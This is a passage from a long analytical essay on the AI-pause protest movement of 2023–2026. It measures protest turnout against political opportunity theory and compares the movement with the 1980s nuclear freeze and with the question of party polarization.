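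Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared movements against nuclear power in France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. All four opposed much the same technology, so politics might explain how they differed. Kitschelt looked at how easily outsiders could influence policy and how well the government could carry policy out. In France and West Germany, where outsiders had little influence, activists occupied building sites and clashed with police. Swedish and American activists relied more on elections, hearings and lawsuits. A government's difficulty in carrying out policy could also help its opponents. American activists could delay a reactor at many stages without persuading the federal government to abandon nuclear power.

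A political opening can also change policy without drawing more people to protests. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) used data on the American civil rights movement to study protests, the founding of organizations and policy outcomes separately. They distinguished a political system's general openness from its openness to one group, and formal changes from signals that activists could notice. Their results varied with the definition of opportunity and the outcome being explained. ControlAI's work in Britain fits the distinction between protest and policy outcomes, since about three staff recruited more than 100 politicians without needing a large protest.

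### Opportunities found after the fact

The theory's main weakness is that almost anything can count as an opportunity once a movement has grown. William Gamson and David Meyer, who were sympathetic to the theory, warned in 1996 that the concept was becoming a sponge that soaked up everything in a movement's surroundings. *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (Goodwin and Jasper, 1999) was harsher, arguing that scholars had stretched the term over many different causes and were strongly biased toward structural explanations, which left too little room for activists' own choices. The sociologist Ruud Koopmans added in 2005 that the same factor, such as repression or a left-wing government, seemed to encourage protest in some studies and discourage it in others.

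A sociologist could have explained larger crowds after Amodei's September essay by saying that the movement had gained an elite ally, and smaller crowds by saying that he had made protest look unnecessary. Trump's "hoax" posts could likewise count as a sign that the government was closed to the movement or as a provocation. To avoid fitting the explanation to any result, one has to choose a prediction in advance. A reasonable prediction is that more people will join and march once powerful people move toward their position, and that the increase will exceed the movement's earlier trend.

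### The counts from 2023 to 2026

Campaigners supplied most of the early British attendance figures. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, Foot (2026) quotes Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, on the group's first protest, which he and one other person attended. Miller gives later figures in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), and a commenter on that post gives lower ones. For the London march of February 2026, PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 people, while a participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed "thousands". The lower figure is more credible because organizers rarely underestimate their own crowds.

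Reporters supplied the American figures in Hunter's *Photos* (2026), Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) and KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). The November figures come from an AFP report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, and from News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

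| Date | Place | Turnout | Source | Political setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | Foot, quoting Miller | Year of the pause letter |
| November 2023 | Britain | About 20 | Commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* | First international AI safety summit |
| Up to spring 2025 | Britain, largest protest | Under 50 | *One year of PauseAI UK* | Trump back in office, no British AI bill |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 | PauseAI | No governing party in favor |
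| July 2026 | San Francisco | "Hundreds" | Hunter | Before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About 24 | Torrez | Five days after Amodei's first essay |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco | About 24 | KQED | Two weeks before the midterms |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | La Nación | After the midterms, before Trump met Xi |
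| 14 November 2026 | Paris | About 100 | Organizer, in La Nación | Before Trump met Xi |
| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" | A News | Two days after the date set for the Commons debate |

Petitions have drawn many more people than marches, though signing online takes far less effort. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 pause letter, and more than 100,000 signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. But the statement's signers backed a conditional ban, not a pause, so the increase doesn't show that support for a pause tripled.

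The protesters didn't all want the same thing either. Those at the November rallies in San Francisco and Paris called for a treaty to ban superintelligence. At the October walkout, some protesters outside OpenAI carried signs objecting to data centers' water use. An organizer quoted in Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* demanded a freeze on AI and "real guardrails" for data centers. At the February march in London, people often mentioned data centers and water, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The table therefore probably overstates how many people marched mainly for a pause.

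Miller estimates that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months. The commenter objected that half of February's marchers came from Pull the Plug, a group that was then focused on AI's existing harms. Starting from about 20 people in November 2023, 27 months earlier, the doubling time is

27 ÷ log₂(300 ÷ 20) ≈ 6.9 months if everyone counts

27 ÷ log₂(150 ÷ 20) ≈ 9.3 months if only PauseAI's half counts

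Miller's estimate holds only if Pull the Plug's marchers count as PauseAI's. Either way, political openings can't easily explain most of the growth, because it came before they appeared. It happened before September 2026, under a hostile American president and a British government that had not introduced the AI bill it promised.

### What changed in September 2026

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and then reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning, about 14 times the rate before the attack. These are PauseAI's own figures, from a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reprints.

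Foot reports that "tens of thousands" signed up to the British campaign within days, but doesn't say who counted them. The figure might include people who signed a petition or joined a mailing list. It is hard to reconcile with the 681 volunteers in an organization that works in 17 countries, so it isn't good evidence of how many people would give their time.

There seem to be no published figures on whether donations also rose. PauseAI UK needed money, since it cost about £100,000 a year to run and in spring 2026 had no funding secured beyond June.

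Turnout fits the theory less well. About two dozen people came to the San Francisco protest on 17 September, far fewer than in July. But the city's two smallest protests were on working days, while the London marches and the November rally were on Saturdays. A fairer comparison is between July and November, when San Francisco's turnout went from "hundreds" to about 150. Even then, there was no sign of growth after the company heads spoke out and the Democrats won Congress.

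London's November march is harder to judge because its turnout is described only as "hundreds". If the February crowd of 300 had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 710 by 21 November. Starting from only PauseAI's 150 marchers and doubling every 9.3 months gives about 290. Both numbers fit the description, so it is impossible to tell from this march whether what happened in September raised turnout above its earlier trend. PauseAI UK organized the march without Pull the Plug, which had called its own for 5 December to demand regulation and democratic oversight.

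### Was it the split or the news?

Sign-ups may have jumped because powerful people disagreed about AI, or because millions of people had just heard that it might kill them. Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay appeared, so PauseAI's sign-ups could have risen before the best-known company heads broke with the policy of developing AI at full speed. Coxon had prestige as an insider but no longer had any power to slow a company down, so he was more a messenger than an elite ally.

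Politicians had also begun to act. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill on 3 September, and Sobel introduced his in Parliament on the day Coxon resigned. But Coxon's posts had reached a very large audience, and it seems unlikely that many new volunteers joined because of a private member's bill in the Commons. Weekly sign-up totals can't separate these causes, but daily figures and a question about why each person joined would help.

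The rise after the Hugging Face attack is a little easier to interpret. It came weeks before Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed slower progress, so their support can't have caused it. Organizing was also spreading by then. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), an August petition, asks the European Union to work toward a temporary pause and cites several incidents of AI systems hacking companies. It also cites warnings from people who build AI, so campaigners were already appealing to both the danger and the experts' authority in August.

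Miller's explanation of PauseAI's growth leaves out politics almost entirely. He thinks each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds form a bell curve, with a few people easily convinced and a few very hard to convince. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold, and PauseAI gives them something to do. This fits the two jumps in sign-ups well, but it doesn't explain why so few of the newly worried turn up at protests.

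Some organizers see an opening. PauseAI UK argued in its invitation to the February march, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, that Amodei and Altman had already acknowledged AI's extreme risks and "should only need a bit more pressure". In October, a Boston organizer told Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) that there was "increasingly political will" and that the grass roots needed to push. Meyer and Minkoff's distinction matters here because a signal can encourage activists even if the law and the government have not changed. Seven months after PauseAI UK's invitation, Altman praised the idea of pacing but still hadn't asked for a pause.

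### Britain and the United States

Comparing Britain with the United States partly controls for the effect of news, because people in both countries heard about Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face attack. Miller writes that London has consistently held larger protests than any other city. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so relative to population, a march of 300 in London is equivalent to one of about 1,500 in the United States.

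Sympathetic legislators alone do not explain turnout, or the United States would have had larger protests. From September 2026 it had a bill for a pause, while Britain's main proposal was a ban on superintelligence that the government refused to support. But protesters outside Downing Street are addressing a prime minister who could pass a pause with his own party's votes, which no Democrat in Congress can do. Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, said on the day of September's protest there that the government should "heed the warnings". On Eisinger's account, people are likely to protest against a government that listens but doesn't agree.

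American institutions also give worried people alternatives to protest. They can vote on a local data center, lobby a state legislature or help a candidate in a primary. Dozens of local measures against data centers passed in November while the pause rallies stayed small. Kitschelt saw a similar pattern in the American campaign against nuclear power, which had less need for confrontation because it had so many official channels. That can explain why people prefer voting to blockades, but the ballot measures dealt with data centers, not frontier AI.

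London has advantages that have little to do with its government. It has hundreds of AI safety researchers and dozens of related organizations, and Miller considers the British public more aware of the danger than people in comparable countries. San Francisco also has many AI safety researchers, but plenty of its other residents depend on the companies the protesters want to stop. Two countries are too few to tell how much of the difference comes from Parliament and how much from who lives nearby.

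Trump's opposition doesn't explain the small American crowds by itself. On 17 October an estimated 9 million people joined the No Kings protests against his administration, according to San Francisco Bay Times' *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026). Three days later, about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco for the national walkout to freeze AI. There were rallies in 50 cities and campuses that day, and if each had been the size of San Francisco's, the total would have been around 1,200 people. No Kings covered many grievances, took place on a Saturday and had an election to work toward, so it would be unreasonable to expect a new AI campaign to match it. But its turnout shows that a president's hostility doesn't prevent large protests when enough Americans care about the cause.

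### What the other explanations leave for opportunity

Weak organization explains the movement's size well in the early years. Miller largely ran the British branch alone until 2025, and Pull the Plug still had only about 300 members in early October 2026. Weak organization explains October's walkout less well. The organizer, Irreplaceable, was founded in August by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions. Its event page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. Partners can lend their names without asking their members to leave work on a Tuesday, so the list may show how many groups sympathized but reveal little about how many would organize.

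The shortage of strongly committed supporters probably matters more. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Pho interviewed Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Few people will do that for any cause, and many AI safety advocates reject disruptive tactics as counterproductive. But a Saturday march takes only an afternoon, and most people who are worried about AI haven't attended one. Very few American voters named AI as their top issue in the midterms, either.

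Extinction may also seem too remote to march about. A protester quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* admitted that his fear sounded "very crazy and very science fiction". When Miller handed out leaflets in Brixton, people talked about schoolchildren's thinking skills and sloppy office work, although younger people mentioned death more often. A charity in Scotland has grown its supporter list from 400 to 4,000 while opposing data centers in the countryside, according to the Guardian. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, calls data centers a "very physical, concrete object of protest".

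Political openings can also help explain the Scottish growth, since a planning authority can refuse a building but has no power over the training of a model. Opportunity therefore affects which AI demand people work for more than how many people worry about AI. It may have added to September's sign-ups and to London's lead over American cities, but it poorly explains why the crowds stayed so small after the openings came. Commitment and the remoteness of the harm explain that better, though neither explanation has been properly tested.

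### When allies make protest seem unnecessary

Support from elites could even have discouraged some people from protesting. Someone who heard Amodei call for pacing AI development, Altman agree and Democrats promise legislation might reasonably conclude that the problem was already being dealt with. The nuclear freeze movement shrank in the 1980s after Democrats took up its demand, although other things changed at the same time.

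By contrast, a hostile government can bring a movement many new members. The American Civil Liberties Union had about 400,000 members before Trump won the 2016 election and more than 1.8 million about 15 months later. The Guardian suggested that he might be having a similar effect on the AI protests when he asked companies to police themselves in September 2026. If so, the campaigns might attract fewer volunteers under a president who took the danger seriously, but have a better chance of getting a law.

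The evidence from September doesn't settle whether reassurance reduced turnout. Sign-ups rose in the week of Amodei's essay, which counts against the idea, but Coxon's warning could have raised them enough to hide a smaller drop caused by reassurance. Experienced organizers are less likely than new supporters to relax, because they know that Amodei rejects a pause and that Schumer hasn't proposed one. Many of the 681 people who volunteered that week had never campaigned on AI before and would more easily mistake a promise of audits for a promise to stop.

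## What happened when Democrats adopted the nuclear freeze?

In their 1984 party platform, Democrats promised to seek a halt to building nuclear weapons, four years after a graduate student had proposed one. The movement that persuaded them was already shrinking. Some AI campaigners now see it as a model, and the journalist Garrison Lovely argues for copying it in *Freeze AI!*, published in The Nation. Rothman (2026) is more skeptical in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

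### From one proposal to a mass movement

In 1979, several peace groups were asking the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst studying for a doctorate at MIT, told them that the great majority of Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

In April 1980 Forsberg and three peace groups published the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. They wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Each country would keep the weapons it had, so neither would fall behind, and reductions could come later. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, Forsberg said the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

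She and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then Middle America, and finally bring the issue into elections. So the move into electoral politics was the campaigners' own idea.

In November 1980, 59% of voters in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a freeze proposal that Randy Kehler and other activists had put on the ballot. Ronald Reagan won the presidency the same day. He proposed a large military build-up, and members of his administration talked about surviving a nuclear war. By September 1981, 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, according to a Gallup poll cited in the Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze in March 1982, and hundreds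 of city councils did so over the next two years.

On 12 June 1982, 1 million people marched to Central Park in New York, according to The Nation, though some estimates at the time were closer to half that. Even half a million is more than 1,000 times the size of PauseAI's largest march. That autumn, voters approved freeze referendums in nine of the ten states that held them, though only 52% voted in favor in California. About a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze in a state or local referendum.

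### How Congress loosened the demand

Forsberg wanted both countries to adopt a freeze. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced a resolution asking the two countries to "decide when and how to achieve" one. This wording made the demand much easier to support, because a senator could sponsor the resolution and still think the right time was ten years away. Two dozen senators had signed on when Lens, a longtime peace activist, drew attention to the wording in *How Deep a Freeze?* He suspected that many of the new supporters still wanted enough weapons for mutual destruction.

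In June the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a freeze by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. But on 5 August the full House voted 204 to 202 for a substitute by William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican. It endorsed a freeze only after both countries had sharply reduced their strategic forces to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Reagan, who had supported a similar proposal, congratulated the House that night (Reagan Library, 1982). Republicans who voted for the substitute could tell voters they supported a freeze while helping the White House block an immediate one.

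Democrats gained 26 House seats in November and tried again. The House debated the freeze for more than 40 hours over seven weeks, according to Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*. NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported that supporters defeated some of the most damaging amendments, including attempts to exempt Reagan's build-up and to make the freeze optional. But the final text called for an "immediate" freeze while keeping the old phrase about deciding when and how, and it exempted submarines, according to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*.

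Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, won a further amendment under which the freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The House passed the resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called the vote a defeat for Reagan but noted that the resolution was non-binding. The next day Reagan described the Levitas amendment as "especially welcome" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983). In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a freeze amendment from Kennedy and Hatfield.

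### Voting for the freeze and for new missiles

The House also voted on particular weapons, including the Pershing II, a medium-range missile intended for West Germany, and the MX, a large new missile that could carry ten warheads to the Soviet Union.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1982 | Remove the money for buying Pershing II missiles | 74 | 311 | Voteview |
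| 5 August 1982 | Replace the freeze with Broomfield's text | 204 | 202 | Voteview |
| 7 December 1982 | Remove $988 million for the MX | 245 | 176 | Voteview |
| 4 May 1983 | Pass the amended freeze resolution | 278 | 149 | Voteview |
| 20 July 1983 | Remove the authority to buy the MX | 207 | 220 | Voteview |

Many members must have voted for both the freeze and the missiles. Of the 278 who supported the freeze in May 1983, at most 207 could have voted against buying the MX in July, and at most eight could have missed that vote. That leaves at least

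278 − 207 − 8 = 63 members

who voted for the freeze and then voted to keep buying the missile. By the same method, at least 78 of the members who voted against Broomfield's substitute in August 1982 had voted two weeks earlier to keep the money for the Pershing II.

Members could defend this combination. The freeze would bind the United States only once the Soviet Union agreed to it, and until then a new missile might give American negotiators something to trade. A presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft made a similar case in April 1983, recommending the MX together with a more flexible approach to arms control. On 24 May, 20 days after the freeze vote, the House backed the commission's recommendations, and Reagan thanked members of both parties in a statement (Reagan Library, 1983).

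The campaign was at its strongest in December 1982, when the House refused to pay for building the MX, five weeks after the referendums. *On the MX, Congress follows public*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that this was the first time in memory that either chamber had voted against a nuclear weapon, and linked the mood in Congress to the elections. The House kept the research funding and later reversed its decision on production, but in 1985 Congress limited deployment to 50 missiles, half as many as Reagan wanted. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) discusses the MX fight among the freeze movement's legislative victories.

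### From the movement to the party

Activists turned to the 1984 elections, as planned in 1980. They set up a political action committee, Freeze Voter, which raised money and sent volunteers to work for sympathetic candidates. According to The Nation, every major candidate in the Democratic presidential primaries endorsed a freeze, including the eventual nominee, Walter Mondale.

This is absorption, in which a party adopts a movement's demand, often in weaker form, as the movement's activists and money move into party work. Looser wording brought more politicians behind the freeze, which gave activists who wanted them in office good reason to spend weekends canvassing for them. But the time and money that went to candidates could not also go to marches, and a candidate who lost could make the freeze look unpopular.

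Mondale lost 49 states. The result looked like a rejection of the freeze, but it was poor evidence of what voters thought about it. Polls had found at least 70% support for a bilateral freeze, and Reagan won 59% of the vote. If voters resembled the people in those polls, at least

70 + 59 − 100 = 29%

of them favored a freeze and chose Reagan anyway. The economy was growing quickly, Mondale had promised to raise taxes, and Reagan had softened his language about the Soviet Union in January. Someone who wanted a freeze might have cared more about any of these things.

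The defeat still hurt the movement. The freeze had begun with a bipartisan appeal but was now closely associated with a losing party. According to the historian Henry Maar, quoted in The Nation, Kehler later regretted working with politicians "who signed on only as an expression of their dissatisfaction with Reagan". In 1987 the national campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group.

### Was the movement absorbed, or did it win?

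*A Winter of Discontent* (Meyer, 1990) traces the freeze movement's growth to changes in nuclear policy that gave dissenters an opportunity, and follows how American political institutions responded to the movement. Meyer's more recent essay, *How to Save the World*, describes a pattern across several movements. Experts who expect to lose an argument inside government turn to the public for help. When the government appears to be dealing with the problem again, even if it hasn't solved it, those experts return to ordinary politics and the movement's simple demand seems less urgent.

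Meyer's example from the 1960s is particularly relevant to safety rules for AI. After a large international movement against nuclear testing, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. They kept testing underground, and the number of tests rose. The treaty had the real benefit of reducing fallout, but it also helped protect the arms race from protest.

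Wittner views the freeze more favorably. He thinks the campaign, with help from other disarmament groups, had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) also found that protest mattered. Knopf argued that it could push presidents toward arms talks by threatening them with electoral losses, strengthening their critics in Congress or supplying ideas to officials who already wanted negotiations.

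There is good evidence that the freeze movement worried the White House. In April 1982, as support for the freeze grew, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". On 9 May he proposed cutting ballistic missile warheads by at least a third. His national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that "the fact that the activists have our attention should be kept secret". The US and Russian arsenals have since shrunk by more than 80%, a much larger change than a freeze would have made.

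But most of the reductions came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and he had his own reasons to want them. Meyer partly accepts that the movement had influence, because he thinks the return of arms control gave Gorbachev more room for reform. The two readings are compatible, since a movement can change a president's policy and lose its members as a result.

A historian trying to separate the freeze movement's influence from Gorbachev's would look for changes in American positions before he took power in March 1985. Reagan's change in language and his offer of May 1982 both came before then, though his critics doubted that the Soviet Union could accept the offer. Dated records of internal meetings would show whether officials changed the details because of the freeze, because European allies were facing protests, or because Reagan already wanted cuts. Memoirs are less useful,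 since officials seldom admit that marchers influenced them.

Finding out why the movement declined requires different evidence. If the Democrats absorbed the movement, local groups that worked for candidates should have lost more activists than groups that stayed out of elections, and the losses should have started soon after party leaders adopted the freeze. If people left because they were less afraid, both kinds of group should have shrunk when Reagan changed his tone, and Republicans should have left as readily as Democrats. Rally attendance counts aren't enough to test these explanations without surveys of who came.

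### Who left the antiwar movement

Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas collected such surveys during the Iraq war. *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011) uses 5,398 responses from demonstrators between 2007 and 2009, along with interviews and observation. According to *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), they went to 27 protests, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco.

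According to a Wall Street Journal summary of the research, reproduced by Econlib (2011), more than 100,000 people came to the largest anti-war protest, on 27 January 2007, but by October 2009 protests drew only hundreds. Over that period the share of protesters who called themselves Democrats fell from about half to about a fifth. Much of the change came after Barack Obama took office. The Democratic share dropped from 37% in January 2009 to 19% in November, while the share from third parties rose from 16% to 34%, according to Truthdig's *Democrats Abandon the Anti-War Movement*. Obama was sending more troops to Afghanistan at the time, so the protesters hadn't simply got what they wanted.

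But the loss of Democrats can't explain the whole collapse. If half of the 100,000 people in January 2007 were Democrats, about 50,000 were not. A crowd of 1,000 that was one-fifth Democratic would contain only 800 others, so nearly all of the non-Democrats had left too. Comparing the largest protest with a small one exaggerates the fall, but the point holds for less extreme examples. Heaney and Rojas also mention changes in how threatened activists felt and in the coalitions that brought them together. Those coalitions may have depended on Democrats' money and work, and if so, losing Democrats would have discouraged others from coming.

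In a later book, summarized by Good Authority, Heaney and Rojas attribute the antiwar movement's decline to Democrats winning Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008. Yet the largest march in their surveys came more than three weeks after the new Democratic Congress first met. If AI protests follow the same pattern, the Democratic majority that takes office in January 2027 is a smaller threat to turnout than a Democratic president would be in 2029.

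### One simple demand

The freeze campaign asked for the same thing in Vermont, California and Congress. AI campaigners ask for several things, and the most popular, a ban or pause on data-center construction, is the least connected with superintelligence. On 3 November 2026 voters approved 43 of 44 such local measures, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Teale (2026), in *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives*, also counts only one vote in favor of data centers. In Sunbury, Ohio, 78% voted for a ban that would block a $2 billion Amazon project.

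These votes resemble the 1982 referendums in number and margins. In 1982, however, voters endorsed the freeze movement's main demand, which they had no power to enforce. The 2026 votes could block a data center but didn't address an AI pause, so a Democrat can fully meet these voters' demands by promising limits on data centers.

AI campaigners are also at an earlier stage than the freeze campaign was in 1984. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found the party's likely presidential candidates avoiding the subject that August. The article also gives campaigners some hope. When Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on data centers, in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked about it said no. Less than a year later, candidates across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses on data center construction.

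If Democrats do take up an AI pause, the loosening of the freeze suggests checking how specific their proposal is. A resolution that urges the United States and China to decide "when and how" to pause would let members vote for it and for subsidies to AI companies in the same month. Members would find it harder to vote for both if a bill named a capability threshold, a starting date and an agency to enforce them. The Sanders–Casar bill leaves less room to support both, but a committee could remove its pause.

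### A rival and a way to check

Sanders often uses the Cold War as his example. In *Yes, we must hit the pause button on AI*, he holds up Reagan and Gorbachev as a model for Trump and Xi. Common Dreams reports that in April 2026 he brought American and Chinese AI experts together at the Capitol to discuss the dangers of uncontrolled AI. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls an international pause "the whole point of our movement".

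The Soviet Union and the United States had roughly equal arsenals in 1980, so a freeze would have left neither clearly behind. If American companies are ahead in AI, a mutual pause would preserve their lead, which might make it easier to sell in Washington and harder to sell in Beijing. A common capability limit that let Chinese companies catch up would be harder to sell in Washington.

The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* argues that China could defeat an agreement without cheating, by exempting military research, disputing American measurements or deciding that one of its models fell below the threshold. Nuclear negotiators also argued over what to count, but they could agree on what a missile was.

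Cheating on an AI pause would also bring different rewards from cheating on a nuclear freeze. In September 1982 the Federation of American Scientists judged that much of a freeze was verifiable and that extra weapons would add little, since each side could already destroy the other. The main danger was political, because Americans who discovered Soviet cheating would lose trust and resume the arms race. A secret improvement in AI could be worth far more to a government than one more warhead in an arsenal of 10,000. Inspectors would therefore need to catch smaller violations, and AI models are easy to copy and move, according to a Foreign Affairs analysis summarized by Dnes.bg.

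Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as a warning. It argues that four countries have acquired the bomb since then, in addition to the five recognized nuclear powers, and that American protection did more than the treaty to stop others. The claim about American protection is plausible. But four more countries in over half a century is far fewer than John F. Kennedy feared in 1963, when he spoke of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The treaty is also a better comparison for stopping new countries from building superintelligence than for persuading those in the lead to stop.

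### Private developers and a faster technology

Governments owned the weapons that Forsberg wanted to freeze. Defense contractors lobbied hard for the MX missile, but the Pentagon was their only customer, so the House could stop production by cutting one budget item. AI companies pay for their models with money from customers and investors, so the freeze movement's most effective tactic in Congress, voting to withhold money, is of little use against frontier AI. Congress would have to forbid the work by law.

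A private company can stop without waiting for Congress, but even a short halt makes it lose ground to competitors. Denar.mk's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој* reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very significant in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

The danger of nuclear war was also easier to picture. Everyone in the freeze movement knew what had happened to Hiroshima. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The next month 24% of Gallup's respondents named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, nearly four times as many as in July. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed people who follow the subject, but according to Dnes.bg's account of the Foreign Affairs analysis, they probably cannot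 sustain political pressure by themselves because they have caused no large-scale damage.

Speed may be the most serious difference between the freeze and an AI pause. More than seven years passed between Forsberg's *Call* and the first treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, in December 1987. Both countries improved their weapons in the meantime, but they could already destroy each other in 1980, so an agreement was still worth having years after freeze activists lost the 1984 election. The same interval after the 2023 pause letter would end in late 2030, and a treaty would be useless if someone had already built an uncontrollable superintelligence.

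## Would party polarization help or hurt the demand for a pause?

The nuclear freeze passed the House because Democrats took it up, but many people came to associate it with Walter Mondale, who lost 49 states in the 1984 presidential election. AI campaigners face a similar choice. They can look for one party to champion a pause and accept that the other will probably turn against it, or they can court both parties and risk getting little from either.

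### The case for choosing a party

A party can give a demand money, staff and a place on the legislative agenda. Franzen (2026) explains in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. According to Miller and colleagues, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that technology executives would "need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

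A governing party can also pass laws that the other party rejects. In 2010 Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance to about 20 million people, without any Republican votes. Republicans tried to repeal much of it in 2017, when they controlled Congress and the presidency, but fell one vote short in the Senate.

Some Democratic pollsters and consultants think their party would gain from a fight over AI. According to Patheos' *AI as Political Issue*, they want Democrats to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI" and to build a populist movement on voters' anger about energy bills and lost jobs. But their advice is about winning elections, and the party could follow all of it without proposing a pause.

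Seth Herd, who worries mainly about extinction, wants campaigners to focus on the presidency. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, he argues that a president who sincerely feared AI could slow its development even without Congress. He expects every nominee to sound cautious about AI by the general election, so voters would have to identify the sincere candidates in the primaries.

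Herd would accept a president from either party and thinks appeals to conservatives could keep the issue balanced between the parties. But if only one party nominated a candidate who wanted to slow AI, Herd's supporters would have to take sides by the summer of 2028.

### The case for keeping both parties

*The Current AI Strategic Landscape*, an essay by a left-wing author, warns that "if this becomes a left v right issue we're in a lot of trouble", though the author thinks such a split is almost inevitable. The essay compares AI to climate change, where the public and experts have opposed governments and corporations. Progress in such a fight is slow at best, and the author doubts there is enough time for that.

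Anton Leicht, a policy specialist who writes about AI politics, worries more about the votes. In *The Flood*, he argues that a bill that needs 60 senators requires a case for AI safety that politicians of every kind can explain to their own voters. He wants donors to fund many separate groups, including conservative ones, because opponents can easily attack a cause represented by a few similar organizations. In *The Devil You Know*, he also urges safety advocates to make a deal with the "tech right". Some on the tech right wondered why they should compromise when they had all the leverage, but they have had less since November.

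Laws passed by one party alone are also easier to undo. In 2022 Democrats passed hundreds of billions of dollars in clean-energy tax credits without Republican votes, and in July 2025 Republicans ended or phased out many of them. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that, over several decades, federal programs were more likely to shrink or end when the balance of parties in Congress had shifted since the programs were created.

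The health care law had some protection from repeal because millions of people would have noticed losing their insurance. A pause would have no such beneficiaries, because nobody could tell that it had spared them a disaster, while the companies would know exactly how much they would gain from repeal.

An international pause would probably need even wider support. The Senate can approve a treaty only with two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if everyone votes, and Democrats will hold 56 seats. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. But in 1999 a treaty banning all nuclear tests won only 48 votes, and all 51 votes against it came from Republicans.

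A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did when he joined the Paris climate agreement, or a political commitment that isn't legally binding, as he did in the Iran nuclear deal. Trump later left both. Congress can also approve an agreement as an ordinary law, which takes 60 Senate votes instead of 67 while the filibuster lasts. It approved the first limits on American and Soviet offensive missiles this way in 1972. Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 without asking the Senate, so even a ratified treaty offers limited protection. Whatever form the agreement took, campaigners would need presidents of both parties to keep it.

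### How climate change divided the parties

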